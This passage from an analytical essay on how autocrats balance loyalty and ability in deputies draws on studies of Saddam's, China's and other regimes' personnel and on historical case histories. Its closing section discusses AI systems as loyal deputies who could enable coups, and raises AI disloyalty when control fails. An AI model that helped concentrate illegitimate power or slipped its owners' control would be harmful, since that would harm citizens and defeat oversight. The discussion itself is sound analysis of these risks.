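Saddam kept or promoted 19 of the 27, or 70%. Even if he purged the four who disappear from the record, he kept 76% of those still alive. Counting the retirements and the accident as removals too lowers this to 19 of 26, or 73%.

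Saddam clearly did not purge his wartime command as a whole. It is unclear whether he removed its ablest members, because McMahon and Slantchev have no separate measure of each man's ability. They treat a commander as competent because he held a senior post when the army was fighting well. Saddam had also had seven years of war to remove able men he distrusted, and anyone he removed before 1987 is missing from the list. Two historians whom McMahon and Slantchev cite describe most of the higher commanders after 1982 as politically reliable professionals. A ruler who has already found such people can keep them without giving up loyalty or competence.

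The period was also short. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he may have kept his generals because he expected to need them again.

McMahon and Slantchev tracked posts, not troops or budgets, so their data also can't be used to test the model's recommendation to control able generals through their resources. They would count a corps commander as retained even if he had lost half his ammunition. They do give an example involving resources from Syria, where the Assad regime gave advanced T-72 tanks first to the units it trusted most. The commanders of those units belonged to Assad's Alawite sect, and some were his relatives.

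### Promotion in China's army

China's army provides a much larger sample. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) draws on the careers of 1,231 senior officers, and a revised version appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2024. Mattingly argues that Chinese leaders favour loyal officers when they fear enemies at home and experienced ones when they fear a foreign war. Dispersing unarmed protesters requires obedient soldiers but little skill, while fighting a foreign army requires skill as well.

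Mattingly counts an officer as tied to a leader if the two served in the same region while the leader held a civilian post with military duties. Xi Jinping, for example, was governor of Fujian province from 1999 to 2002 and regularly met the region's commanders on defence mobilisation committees. Mattingly measures professionalism in two ways, by whether an officer graduated from a university or military academy and by whether he had fought in a war since 1949.

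The main analysis covers the years 1978 to 2019 and includes 674 officers who had reached at least deputy commander or deputy commissar of a military region. (A commissar is a political officer who monitors the commander's loyalty to the party.) Mattingly asked which of them went on to a full command or to the party's Central Committee, which has about 200 members and helps choose the top leadership. The table gives the change in an officer's chances, in percentage points, after allowing for age, service as a commissar and other background factors.

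| Officer's background | Joining the Central Committee | Reaching a full command or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | +15 | +17 |
| University or academy training | +9 | +9 |
| Combat experience | +24 | +21 |

Mattingly concludes that loyalty to individual leaders is paramount, but in both columns combat experience made more difference than a tie to the leader. The leaders seem to have wanted both loyalty and combat experience. Ties helped officers get into the Central Committee under Deng Xiaoping and Xi, but had no clear effect under Jiang Zemin or Hu Jintao.

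Chinese leaders seemed to put more weight on loyalty when the threat was domestic and on competence when it was foreign. Mattingly treats the party congresses of 1987 and 2012 as times of domestic threat, the first because of mass protests and splits in the leadership, the second because of a challenge from the politician Bo Xilai. Around these congresses, 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. Around the 1997 congress, when China and the United States were in dispute over Taiwan, 23% of the generals had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% at other times.

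If the domestic finding is right, it supports Paine's model, in which a ruler prefers a personalist army when any army could beat the outsiders he faces. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler would have no reason to change his criteria.

Ties to the army can harm a civilian politician by making them look like a rival, even though the same ties can make a general look safe. According to PoliSciData's summary of *Networks of Coercion*, a 2025 article by Tyler Jost and Mattingly, Chinese politicians with military connections may still find a place in the political system, but the connections seem to count against them at the very top.

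### Which years were dangerous?

Mattingly's results on threats depend on which years he counts as threatening. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced his main results from his data. When they defined the periods of domestic threat in other, data-driven ways, the results differed substantially in size, precision and direction. The findings on foreign threats were more stable in direction but also varied in size.

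In *Response to Jetter and Swasito*, Mattingly (2024) questioned the quality of Jetter and Swasito's alternative data and whether it measured the right thing. He argued that scoring threats requires detailed knowledge of the country. Such knowledge surely helps in spotting a split inside a secretive leadership. But a scholar who chooses the dangerous years by judgment may already know who was promoted in them, and there are very few such periods.

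The periods also changed between versions of the study. According to an unsigned replication, *The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion*, the published article counts 1990–93 and 2012–15 as years of domestic threat and 2000–02 as years of foreign threat. The replication reproduces every published figure and then tests how much each depends on the dates. A tie to the sitting chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raised an officer's chance of promotion by 13 percentage points more in the years of domestic threat than in other years. Most of this difference comes from 1990–93. With 2012–15 alone, the difference is 7 points and could easily be due to chance.

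The evidence on foreign threats is weaker still. Combat experience added 7 points in 2000–02, but moving this window by even one year makes the result statistically insignificant. Officers who had fought Vietnam as juniors in 1979 were also becoming senior enough for top posts around 2000, so more veterans could have risen simply because more were eligible.

Both domestic windows also cover the early years of a new chairman of the commission. Jiang took over in November 1989 and Xi in November 2012. A new chairman has good reason to promote officers he knows, whether or not he feels threatened. Hu's takeover in 2004 falls outside the windows, so it might have shown whether a new chairman does this without a domestic threat. But Mattingly thinks Hu struggled to promote his own people because Jiang, his predecessor, kept so much influence.

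### Moving ministers instead of dismissing them

A ruler who distrusts a deputy can move him to another post rather than dismiss him. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) covers the cabinets of 402 authoritarian rulers in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In an average year, 22% of ministers left the cabinet for good (dismissals), and 18% changed posts or returned after an absence (reshuffles).

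Rulers who dismissed more ministers were more likely to lose power in the following year, while those who reshuffled more were less likely to. The estimated yearly risk of losing office rises from 6.5% for a ruler who dismisses no ministers to 23.5% for one who dismisses all of them. It falls from 12% for a ruler who reshuffles none to 4% for one who reshuffles all. Few rulers go to these extremes. Dismissing 30% of ministers instead of 10% raises the estimated risk from about 7.5% to 10%.

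Baturo and Olar think dismissals frighten the remaining ministers. Ministers who expect to be next have more reason to plot and less reason to take difficult decisions. President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided on 24 July 2023 to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later. In Angola, Nito Alves launched a coup six months after losing the interior ministry in 1976, and it failed only because Cuban troops intervened.

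Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus has given most of his former security chiefs other senior posts. Of the eight men who headed his KGB between 1994 and 2020, two became secretaries of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two took over important state companies, and one retired. None stayed long enough to build a personal power base in the service, and each could expect a comfortable life after leaving it. Lukashenko survived the mass protests of 2020 without a significant defection. In terms of Zakharov's model, he had made staying with the regime more attractive than any outside option.

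This approach might let a ruler employ able people without leaving them anywhere long enough to become dangerous. It also reduces competence, because a minister who has just learned one job must start another. Mobutu Sese Seko reshuffled his cabinet in Zaire some 60 times, and his ministers knew that they could return to government no matter how inefficient or corrupt they were. But across all the regimes, Baturo and Olar found no clear link between reshuffles and national income. Dismissals were linked to lower income, with GDP per head about 1.5% lower when a fifth of the cabinet was replaced.

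The main difficulty is telling whether dismissals put a ruler in danger or result from it, since rulers already in trouble may dismiss more ministers than secure ones do. Baturo and Olar control for protests, failed coups, economic growth and the type of regime. They find that the length of a ruler's tenure does not predict how many people he dismisses, and that dismissals do not harm the ruler after a failed coup, when he has better information about who is disloyal. Their controls cannot account for plots that the ruler noticed but the researchers did not.

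Baturo and Olar's explanation of reshuffles has less support than their explanation of dismissals. Higher dismissal rates were associated with an increase of about 4.5 percentage points in the risk of a coup attempt. If reshuffles prevent ministers from plotting together, they should reduce that risk, but Baturo and Olar found no significant effect. They argue that reshuffles work mostly by raising ministers' confidence in their own future, but they have no way of measuring that confidence. Even so, a minister with more confidence and fewer allies should be less inclined to attempt a coup.

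Baturo and Olar's counting method also blurs the distinction between dismissal and reshuffling. A KGB chief who becomes an ambassador and never returns to the cabinet would count as dismissed, although he is the kind of well-treated official the theory describes. A minister who leaves and comes back counts as reshuffled, and a ruler who lasts longer has more time to bring people back. Baturo and Olar get similar results when they treat every departure as a dismissal, so this second problem does not seem to explain the finding.

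The pattern also appeared in communist Politburos between 1917 and 1991, where dismissing members was again associated with a higher risk of the leader losing power. This sample has only 34 changes of leader and too few reshuffles to draw conclusions about reshuffling. The cabinet data also exclude rulers, so they can't be used to study those who, like Idi Amin, took the post of defence minister instead of appointing someone else.

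Neither dataset measures how able a minister was. Dismissals are also more common in democracies, at 32% of the cabinet a year. A dismissed minister there can pursue another career and has no need to overthrow the leader, and voters rather than ministers usually decide whether the leader stays.

### The removal of China's top generals

Xi has relied heavily on dismissals in the army. In October 2022 the party appointed six officers to serve under him on the Central Military Commission, and four years later only one of them was still a member.

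| Officer | Role on the commission | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party and army in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Lost his posts in October 2023, expelled in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September 2026 |
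| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025, joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

AFP's *China removes high-ranking officers Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from key military body* (2026) reports that Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the commission on 28 August 2026, seven months after the investigation was announced. The Politburo approved their expulsion on 21 September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives the official findings that the two had formed self-serving cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. Their cases then went to military prosecutors.

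Xi has begun to fill the gaps. In July 2026 he promoted Zhang Shuguang, who now runs the commission's discipline inspection, and Wang Gang, the commander of the air force, to full general, China's highest active rank, according to Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026). New generals had taken over key commands by August, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In late October the party raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the commission's only remaining general.

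Zhang Shengmin, who investigated other officers, has done best among the top officers who survived the purges. He made his career as a political officer, not as a commander of troops. War on the Rocks explains that such officers exist to protect the party's authority within the army, and that one of his main tasks in recent years was managing the purges.

### What outsiders can infer from the purge

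Observers widely see the removals as an attempt to secure the army's loyalty to the party and to Xi, as Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reports. The official charges include disloyalty but no plot, and the authorities have published no evidence that outsiders could check. A Chinese general can be "disloyal to the party" by ignoring instructions or building his own following, without intending a coup.

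The corruption charges do not establish Xi's motive for the purges. An officer who sells promotions collects bribes and also fills the army with people who owe him their posts. Xi could want to remove him because of the money, the network, or both. If many senior officers took bribes, guilt alone would not explain why Xi removed some and not others. Baturo and Olar mention anti-corruption campaigns as one way rulers disguise a purge.

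Both vice chairmen Xi removed had looked loyal by the usual measures. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) calls Zhang Youxia a close ally of Xi, and Zhang's father fought alongside Xi's in the civil war. He Weidong served in Fujian while Xi held office there. Depending on whether the charges of disloyalty are true, these ties either failed to make the men loyal or failed to convince Xi that they were. Mattingly's measure, which is based on shared postings, would probably count He Weidong as tied to Xi but miss Zhang, whose link was through his family.

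Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few senior officers who had seen combat, both on the Vietnamese border. Xi removed them during tension with the United States over Taiwan, when Mattingly's theory would lead us to expect him to value their experience. With a party congress due in 2027, domestic worries may have mattered more to him. Mattingly makes no prediction for periods when both threats are high, so the case is consistent with his theory but does not test it.

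The wider purge also included senior operational commanders. According to War on the Rocks, they made up 29 of 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, including two former heads of the command that would fight a war over Taiwan. But if operational commanders hold about two-thirds of the posts at that level, a purge that ignored ability would produce about the same share. Outsiders would also need to know how good the purged officers were compared with those who stayed.

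Nobody can yet say whether the replacements are worse than their predecessors. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and foreigners cannot see how its officers perform in exercises, so Xinhua's claim that the expulsions made the army more effective in combat is as hard to check as the opposite view. The effect of the vacancies is easier to assess. Having acting commanders in many senior posts, however talented they are, is likely to make it harder for the army to coordinate a large operation, and may also make it harder to coordinate a coup.

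### Ties as a source of information

Most of these studies treat a tie to the ruler as a sign of loyalty, but a ruler also knows more about the ability of people he has worked with. Suppose officers' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a ruler knows four candidates well and nothing about the rest. The best of the four will have an ability of 80 on average, while a stranger picked at random will average 50. A ruler who cared only about ability would still promote his acquaintance, and a researcher would record the promotion as favouritism.

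As party secretary of Zhejiang province between 2002 and 2007, Xi Jinping attended almost one workshop on military affairs a month and met regional officers such as Cai Yingting, whom he later promoted to full general. Mattingly sees these meetings as a chance to exchange favours and build trust, but they also gave Xi a chance to learn how competent the officers were.

The published version of Mattingly's study compares the same officer before and after a leader he knows takes power. This removes the effect of any talent that was visible to everyone, but the new leader may promote the officer out of trust or because he privately knows how able the officer is. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how well officers performed after promotion. If leaders promote acquaintances mainly because they know their ability, those acquaintances should do at least as well as the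 strangers they promote. Saddam's early commanders did badly, but he had taken their party membership as a sign of military skill, so their poor performance does not prove that he knowingly gave up competence.

The records also over-represent rulers who survived long enough to leave them. Baturo and Olar observe each cabinet once a year, usually in July, so a ruler who took power in August and fell the following June would not appear. The officers in Mattingly's sample had already reached the deputy command of a region, so it excludes any whom a nervous superior had held back earlier. No general has overthrown the Chinese regime, and Saddam kept power until a foreign invasion in 2003. Rulers who misjudged their deputies most badly may have fallen too soon for anyone to compile a list of their appointments.

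## Case histories of safe and able appointees

Case histories cover rulers who fell too soon to leave good personnel records. They can also show what a ruler knew when he made an appointment, whom he turned down, and the order in which things went wrong.

### Marcos and his bodyguard

In August 1981 Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine dictator, needed a new chief of staff for his armed forces. According to Pascual's *How Ver became AFP chief of staff* (1998), Marcos had three candidates. Fabian Ver commanded the force that guarded the president. Fidel Ramos, a West Point graduate, ran the Philippine Constabulary, the national police force, and Prospero Olivas headed its Manila command. Marcos chose Ver, his longtime bodyguard.

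Ramos had the stronger record as a soldier, with combat experience in Korea, in Vietnam and against communist rebels at home, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reports. He had also become a brigadier general in 1971, a year before Ver, and the date of appointment normally decided seniority. But Ramos's appointment was provisional until a congressional commission could meet, and the commission confirmed Ver first. A government lawyer devised the theory that seniority depended on the date of confirmation, which gave Marcos a legal reason to call Ver senior.

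Both men were relatives of Marcos, so family ties do not explain the choice. Ver's position depended much more on Marcos personally than Ramos's did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos aide almost as influential as ever* describes Ver in 1985 as living in the palace grounds with almost unlimited access to the president. His three sons held key posts in the presidential guard, and one, Irwin, was its intelligence chief and chief of staff (The Christian Science Monitor's *Role of Ver family in military*). Ramos was popular with younger officers and American officials, so he could expect a career after Marcos and had, in the terms of Zakharov's model, the better outside option.

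Ver had degrees in law and police administration and had trained with the Los Angeles police, according to UP Vanguard's *General Fabian C. Ver*. This prepared him well to guard a president and watch his opponents, but not to lead an army against insurgents. Marcos may not have minded. The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) that he built his security forces mainly to prevent a coup, which he feared would let another elite family replace him. In her dissertation, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013), she finds that such forces, internally divided and recruited from a narrow part of society, know less about the population and use more violence against it. State violence in the Philippines rose steadily under Marcos.

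Ver took leave in 1984, after a fact-finding board accused him of complicity in the murder of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino. Ramos became acting chief of staff, but Ver kept running the largest intelligence agency, and his protégés still got most of the top promotions. In February 1986, after a disputed election, the regime discovered a coup plot by officers close to the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile. Enrile and Ramos then rebelled openly, and huge crowds gathered to protect them. Marcos and Ver fled three days later.

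A better general might not have saved Marcos. In *Final Hours in Malacañang*, Irwin Ver writes that the crowds, especially the nuns holding rosaries, confounded his father, General Fabian Ver, who resisted advice to use force. But on live television, Fabian Ver asked Marcos for permission to attack, and Marcos refused. Neither version is reliable, because Irwin Ver wrote to clear his father's name and Marcos knew the country was watching.

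Marcos had judged Ver's loyalty correctly, but he was less careful with Ramos, whom he passed over and made vice chief of staff. This left a rival with both a grievance and high rank. Most of the formal models compare candidates for a single post and leave out what the rejected candidate does next.

### Saddam Hussein's relatives in command

Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear his officers. The Iraqi army staged seven coups between 1936 and 1941 and took part in several more before his party seized power in 1968. One of his generals remembered him comparing the army to a pet tiger. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, the dissertation on which she based her book *The Dictator's Army* (2015), traces how he tried to control the army and how this hurt its performance in battle.

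In the late 1970s Saddam gave key military posts to relatives from his home town of Tikrit. A cousin became defence minister and purged officers who might be disloyal. Saddam also promoted some lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. He sent few officers to train in the Soviet Union because he feared they would come home with communist ideas. During the war with Iran, officers hid their losses from him because they were afraid of his reaction.

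Iraq could buy far more and better weapons than Iran, but for six years it could not turn this advantage into victory. It survived partly because Iran's new rulers distrusted their professional soldiers as much as Iraq's rulers distrusted theirs.

Saddam began to relax some of these controls in 1982, when the war was going badly, and went much further in 1986 and 1987. He made the largest changes in the Republican Guard, a force created in 1963 to protect the regime from coups.

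| Area | Early in the war | Republican Guard after 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Relatives, Tikritis and party members preferred | Battlefield initiative rewarded, incompetent relatives removed |
| Training | Restricted | Day and night, with full-size models of Iranian positions |
| Command | Most decisions made in Baghdad, officers moved often | More authority for field commanders, constant rotation ended |

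In 1988 Iraq regained nearly all the territory it had lost in the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire. Chemical weapons and American intelligence also helped, but Iraq had used chemical weapons since 1983 without breaking the stalemate, so those weapons can't fully explain its victories. Talmadge's case is strong because the ruler, the country and the enemy stayed the same while the treatment of one force changed.

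While Saddam was opening the Republican Guard to able officers, he created a Special Republican Guard to protect himself in Baghdad and staffed it mainly from the original Guard. He gave more weight to ability in the units that fought Iran but still chose men for loyalty in the units closest to him. A ruler with enough separate forces can therefore make the trade-off differently in each.

When the war ended, Saddam removed much of the Guard's wartime leadership. This is compatible with McMahon and Slantchev's finding that he kept or promoted most of his high command, because their list covers the leaders of all the armed forces, and a purge of the Guard's commanders would hardly affect the total.

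Saddam Hussein's relatives could also betray him. Hussein Kamel, a cousin and son-in-law who had run both a security service and Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to United Nations inspectors. He went back the next year, and members of his own clan killed him. No relative or general overthrew Saddam, though. Quinlivan (1999) recalls in *Coup-proofing* that many observers expected a coup after Iraq's defeat in 1991, but few still did after years of waiting.

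### Generals who seemed to have no following

Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, chose a new army chief from eight lieutenant generals in late 1975. Bhutto had won office in an election, but the law gave him little protection against the army. The outgoing chief, Tikka Khan, recommended the third most senior candidate, with the most senior as his second choice. Bhutto appointed the most junior, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. According to Criterion Quarterly, a Pakistani journal, nobody has publicly admitted to recommending Zia.

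Bhutto thought that Zia would depend on him because Zia came from a refugee family and belonged to the Arain, a community with little influence in the officer corps. According to Dawn, Bhutto also expected lasting loyalty from a junior officer he had promoted so far. Zia encouraged this belief. He swore loyalty to Bhutto with his hand on the Quran. When he presided over the trial of officers accused of plotting a coup, he briefed Bhutto on it directly, often bypassing Tikka Khan.

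Zia's professional record was modest. An instructor on a staff course in 1953 told him he would never make a staff officer, and the Los Angeles Times' *Career Soldier Zia Became One of Asia's Canniest Political Leaders* calls him competent but undistinguished as late as 1976. In 1970 he was in Jordan to help train its army, and when civil war broke out he took a leading part in the fighting without authority. His superior wanted him court-martialled, but a powerful patron in Pakistan rescued him. Bhutto seems to have taken the episode as proof that Zia would do anything for a ruler. He could equally have taken it as a warning that Zia broke rules when it suited him and had friends who would protect him.

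In July 1977, after months of street protests against Bhutto, Zia overthrew him. Zia's regime hanged Bhutto in 1979. Zia's lack of a following had not mattered, because Pakistani soldiers obey their chief whatever his background, so the post itself gave him power.

Zia may have been ambitious all along, as Criterion Quarterly argues. The CIA reported at the time that he had been among the generals most reluctant to act, and that his subordinates may have pushed him into it. If so, his weakness endangered Bhutto, since a chief with more authority might have restrained the other generals. A US diplomat recalls in ADST's *Sins of the Father* (2013) that Zia acted while Saudi mediators were trying to arrange a compromise that for a time looked possible. This suggests ambition instead, because Zia had less reason to think that only the army could restore order.

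Milton Obote of Uganda had evidence that his general, Idi Amin, was loyal. In February 1966 Obote, then prime minister, was in conflict with the king of Buganda, the country's largest kingdom, and distrusted the army commander, Shaban Opolot. By one account in the Daily Monitor, Obote invited Amin, Opolot's deputy, to stage a coup. Amin refused and said Obote should take over with his support. In May Amin led the attack on the king's palace. Obote then made him army commander in place of Opolot, who was already in prison (Daily Monitor's *How Amin became Field Marshal*). Amin was a northerner like Obote, who thought northerners had no ethnic grievance that a coup would address.

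Some people close to the regime underestimated Amin but did not trust him. The Daily Monitor's *How the 1971 overthrow of President Obote was hatched* quotes a document that calls for promoting officers from Obote's Langi ethnic group. The document describes Amin as "not bright" but warns that he might join forces with cleverer officers. Amin's popularity with the soldiers helped him more than schooling would have.

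Carleton College's *The Case of Dr. Milton Obote of Uganda* explains that Obote spent the next few years isolating Amin and promoting Langi and Acholi officers. Amin felt threatened and took power in January 1971, while Obote was abroad. The sequence suggests that Obote first took away most of Amin's reasons to stay loyal, though a dataset might record only that a trusted commander turned on his ruler. Baturo and Olar would similarly expect a minister to have less reason to stay loyal if he thinks he will be dismissed next.

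Even this explanation is uncertain. The Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the 1971 Uganda Coup* reports that diplomats saw few signs of preparation, and that some observers suspected Israeli or British involvement. Case histories suggest motives better than statistics do, but they often can't prove them.

### A prefect whose rank ruled him out

The Roman emperor Tiberius relied on Lucius Aelius Sejanus, who from about AD 15 commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops in Rome. Nobody doubted his competence. He seemed safe because he was an equestrian, a member of the order below the senators, and Romans expected an emperor to come from the highest nobility.

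Sejanus brought the Guard's scattered units together in one camp at Rome. In AD 26 Tiberius left Rome for good. The historian Tacitus describes Sejanus shielding him with his body when a cave collapsed on them on the journey south. Tiberius then settled on Capri, where Sejanus controlled much of the news that reached him. Over the same years the leading members of the imperial family died or went into exile or prison, and Sejanus had a hand in several of their downfalls. He also asked to marry the widow of Tiberius's son, which would have brought him into the family, but Tiberius refused.

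In October AD 31, Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another equestrian, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the day it was read. Historians still disagree about whether Sejanus was plotting against Tiberius, partly because most of Tacitus's account of that year is lost. Tiberius may have destroyed an able and loyal deputy out of fear. But if Sejanus was plotting, his low rank had only made him seek power less directly, through marriage and the removal of heirs.

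The Praetorian prefect Macro was no safer. He helped Caligula succeed Tiberius in AD 37, and Tacitus writes that Macro had Tiberius smothered. The bar on equestrians becoming emperor did not last, as a later prefect, the equestrian Macrinus, took the throne in 217.

### Eunuchs

Other rulers looked for deputies who were even less eligible to replace them. Chinese and Byzantine emperors gave high office to eunuchs, who had usually been castrated in childhood or youth and could not father heirs. Many eunuchs had no powerful relatives, and Byzantine custom barred them from the throne because an emperor had to be physically whole.

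In the model of Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, an able deputy may want the throne for himself. A bar on his becoming ruler should work well against that danger. If nobody would accept him as ruler, he would gain nothing from a coup, however able he was, and the ruler could hire the best person available.

The bar removes only this reason for disloyalty. A eunuch can still take a bribe from the ruler's enemies, as in Egorov and Sonin's models, or hope to serve the next ruler, as in Zakharov's.

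Emperor Justinian's war in Italy shows how much a safe and able general can achieve. The historian Procopius reports that in 540 the Goths offered to make Justinian's general Belisarius emperor in the west. Belisarius only pretended to accept, but Justinian called him home. When Belisarius returned to Italy in 544, he had so few troops that he achieved little. Justinian later sent the eunuch Narses with a large army and plenty of money, and Narses defeated the main Gothic force in 552. Perhaps Justinian gave Narses resources that he would not have dared to give a possible rival, which would be an example of the rationing that McMahon and Slantchev describe. But plague and a war with Persia had also left Justinian short of men and money in the 540s.

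In China under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs gained power without taking the throne. After a mutiny drove Emperor Dezong from his capital in 783, he decided that his generals were unreliable and put eunuchs in charge of the palace armies. The eunuchs already controlled access to the emperor, and now they also had the soldiers to decide who succeeded him. According to the *New Book of Tang*, an eleventh-century official history, eunuchs chose seven of the eight emperors who came to the throne between 820 and 888. In 835 Emperor Wenzong backed a plan to kill the leading eunuchs, but they found out and killed his ministers.

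Eunuchs could not take the throne themselves, but a prince who hoped to become emperor could promise them more than the current emperor gave them. Because they controlled the succession, they stood to gain a great deal by switching sides. An emperor could reduce this danger by settling the succession early, but then he would have to worry about an impatient heir.

The bar on eunuchs taking the throne lasts only as long as other people respect it. Agha Mohammad Khan, castrated as a boy by a rival of his family, conquered most of Iran and had himself crowned shah in 1796. He had no sons, but a nephew succeeded him, and the dynasty ruled until 1925.

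### Foreign guards

Foreigners have no local family or following, so they should find it hard to rule in their own right. In the late 980s the Byzantine emperor Basil II, whose own generals were in revolt, brought in several thousand warriors from Kievan Rus. They helped him win, and Byzantine emperors kept a foreign guard for centuries afterwards.

The caliphs in Iraq fared worse with the guard of Turkish soldiers, many of them bought as slaves, that they built in the ninth century. In 861 Turkish officers killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil, possibly with his son's support. Four more caliphs reigned over the next nine years, and soldiers deposed or killed at least three of them. In Egypt, slave soldiers killed their sultan in 1250 and then ruled the country themselves. These guards started out isolated but grew into a large group with its own leaders and an interest in pay.

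Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, tested whether foreign recruits protect modern dictators, using data from 1946 to 2010. They counted a regime as recruiting foreigners if it had an open policy that lasted at least six months and brought in at least 100 people. Coup attempts occurred in 6.2% of country-years. After allowing for wealth, conflict, military spending and the ruler's personal power, they reported that attempts were 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points less likely where foreigners served. However, their coefficients roughly halve the odds of an attempt, which implies a difference closer to 3 points. Mass uprisings were also less likely to begin where foreigners served.

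Recruiting foreigners into the army may protect a ruler from coups for two reasons. Foreigners owe their jobs to the ruler, so they will probably fight for him, and local plotters find it hard to coordinate with officers they do not know. Idi Amin, for example, filled about three-quarters of his army with non-Ugandans while he ruled Uganda. When officers rebelled in 1974 and captured Kampala, units under commanders from Zaire and Sudan defeated them.

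But dictators who have already concentrated power in their own hands are more likely to start recruiting foreigners, and some of them may have faced fewer plots anyway. The estimates also weaken in some additional tests. Starting the policy may also be risky, since *Foreign legionnaires and military mutinies* argues that local soldiers resent the competition for pay and promotion and become more likely to mutiny.

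The study does not measure how able the recruits were. Some rulers hire foreigners for their expertise, but others hire them because too few citizens will serve. Foreigners may also know too little of the language or the country to gather intelligence. The finding supports the idea that outsiders are safer, but a ruler could not rely on it to find a brilliant intelligence chief. The study also covers recruits of every rank, whereas the Turkish officers who killed al-Mutawakkil were already powerful at court.

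### The appointments nobody remembers

Suppose 100 rulers promote junior generals in the hope of gratitude, and five of those generals later overthrow them. Historians will write about the five, but to judge whether promoting juniors is a mistake, we would also need to know about the other 95 and how often senior generals stage coups. One of the forgotten cases is Tikka Khan, Bhutto's army chief before Zia. He let Bhutto interfere in promotions and supported him completely for four years, and Bhutto was looking for the same qualities in Zia.

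How an appointment turns out also affects which stories about it survive. Filipinos tell a joke in which Marcos asks each of his three candidates to add five and five, and Ver answers ten, with seven for Marcos and three for himself. Pascual, who repeats the joke, calls it apocryphal. In a more serious story, Bhutto tells his wife that he has found the next army chief after a visit from an attentive Zia. That story comes from another general's memoirs, published after everyone knew what Zia had done.

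The reason for an appointment is sometimes unknown. In April 1975, as the rest of the South Vietnamese army collapsed, its 18th Division held the town of Xuan Loc for 11 days against a much larger force. Talmadge gives much of the credit to the division's commander, Le Minh Dao. South Vietnam's leaders usually promoted officers for political loyalty, and Talmadge could not establish whether Dao had risen because of his ability or in spite of it.

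## The argument that AI could supply ability without disloyalty

Bhutto chose a general who seemed to have no following, and the Tang emperors gave their palace armies to eunuchs who could not take the throne. Both wrongly believed that these deputies had nothing to gain from treason. A ruler today might think an AI system fits that description better. It could do a security chief's work, and it has no use for a bribe, a high office or a safe exile. Its owner can copy it, test it and replace it. If all this is true, the ruler no longer has to accept less able deputies for the sake of loyalty.

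The writers who have done most to develop this argument mean it as a warning. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, and would then need almost no human support to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry about what citizens would lose. A government today cannot antagonize its security forces too much, because they can overthrow it or let others do so, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, which could make it attractive to a dictator who fears his own security forces.

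### Whether AI can do the work

The argument is strongest for surveillance. At its height the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, and still could not keep track of everyone. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives these figures in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024). He argues that a future dictator like Ceaușescu could collect information through phones, cameras and drones and use AI to analyse it. Iran already uses facial recognition to catch women driving without a hijab, and may confiscate their cars.

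A camera can detect a missing hijab but not a plot among generals. Phone and travel records might have revealed Salah Gosh's meetings before the coup in Sudan, but a security chief has innocent reasons for all of them. An AI system would have had to work out what he and the others intended.

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent officers, because few officers are plotting at any one time. Suppose that five out of 1,000 officers are conspirators, and that the system identifies all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. The ruler receives a list of about 25 officers, 20 of whom are innocent. If he arrests everyone on it, he may frighten other officers into joining a plot.

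The claim that AI can also replace the armed men is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues expect increasingly capable autonomous military units. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), commanders will inevitably conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because the systems are faster, possibly cheaper and free of human limitations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technical progress. This objection does little to weaken the case for automated surveillance, which some governments already use, but it matters a good deal to the case for an army without soldiers.

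### What would tempt an AI system

Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of personal conviction, unlike human officials. The argument depends on that condition. Each of the formal models identifies a different reason for disloyalty, so they help to show what happens when control fails.

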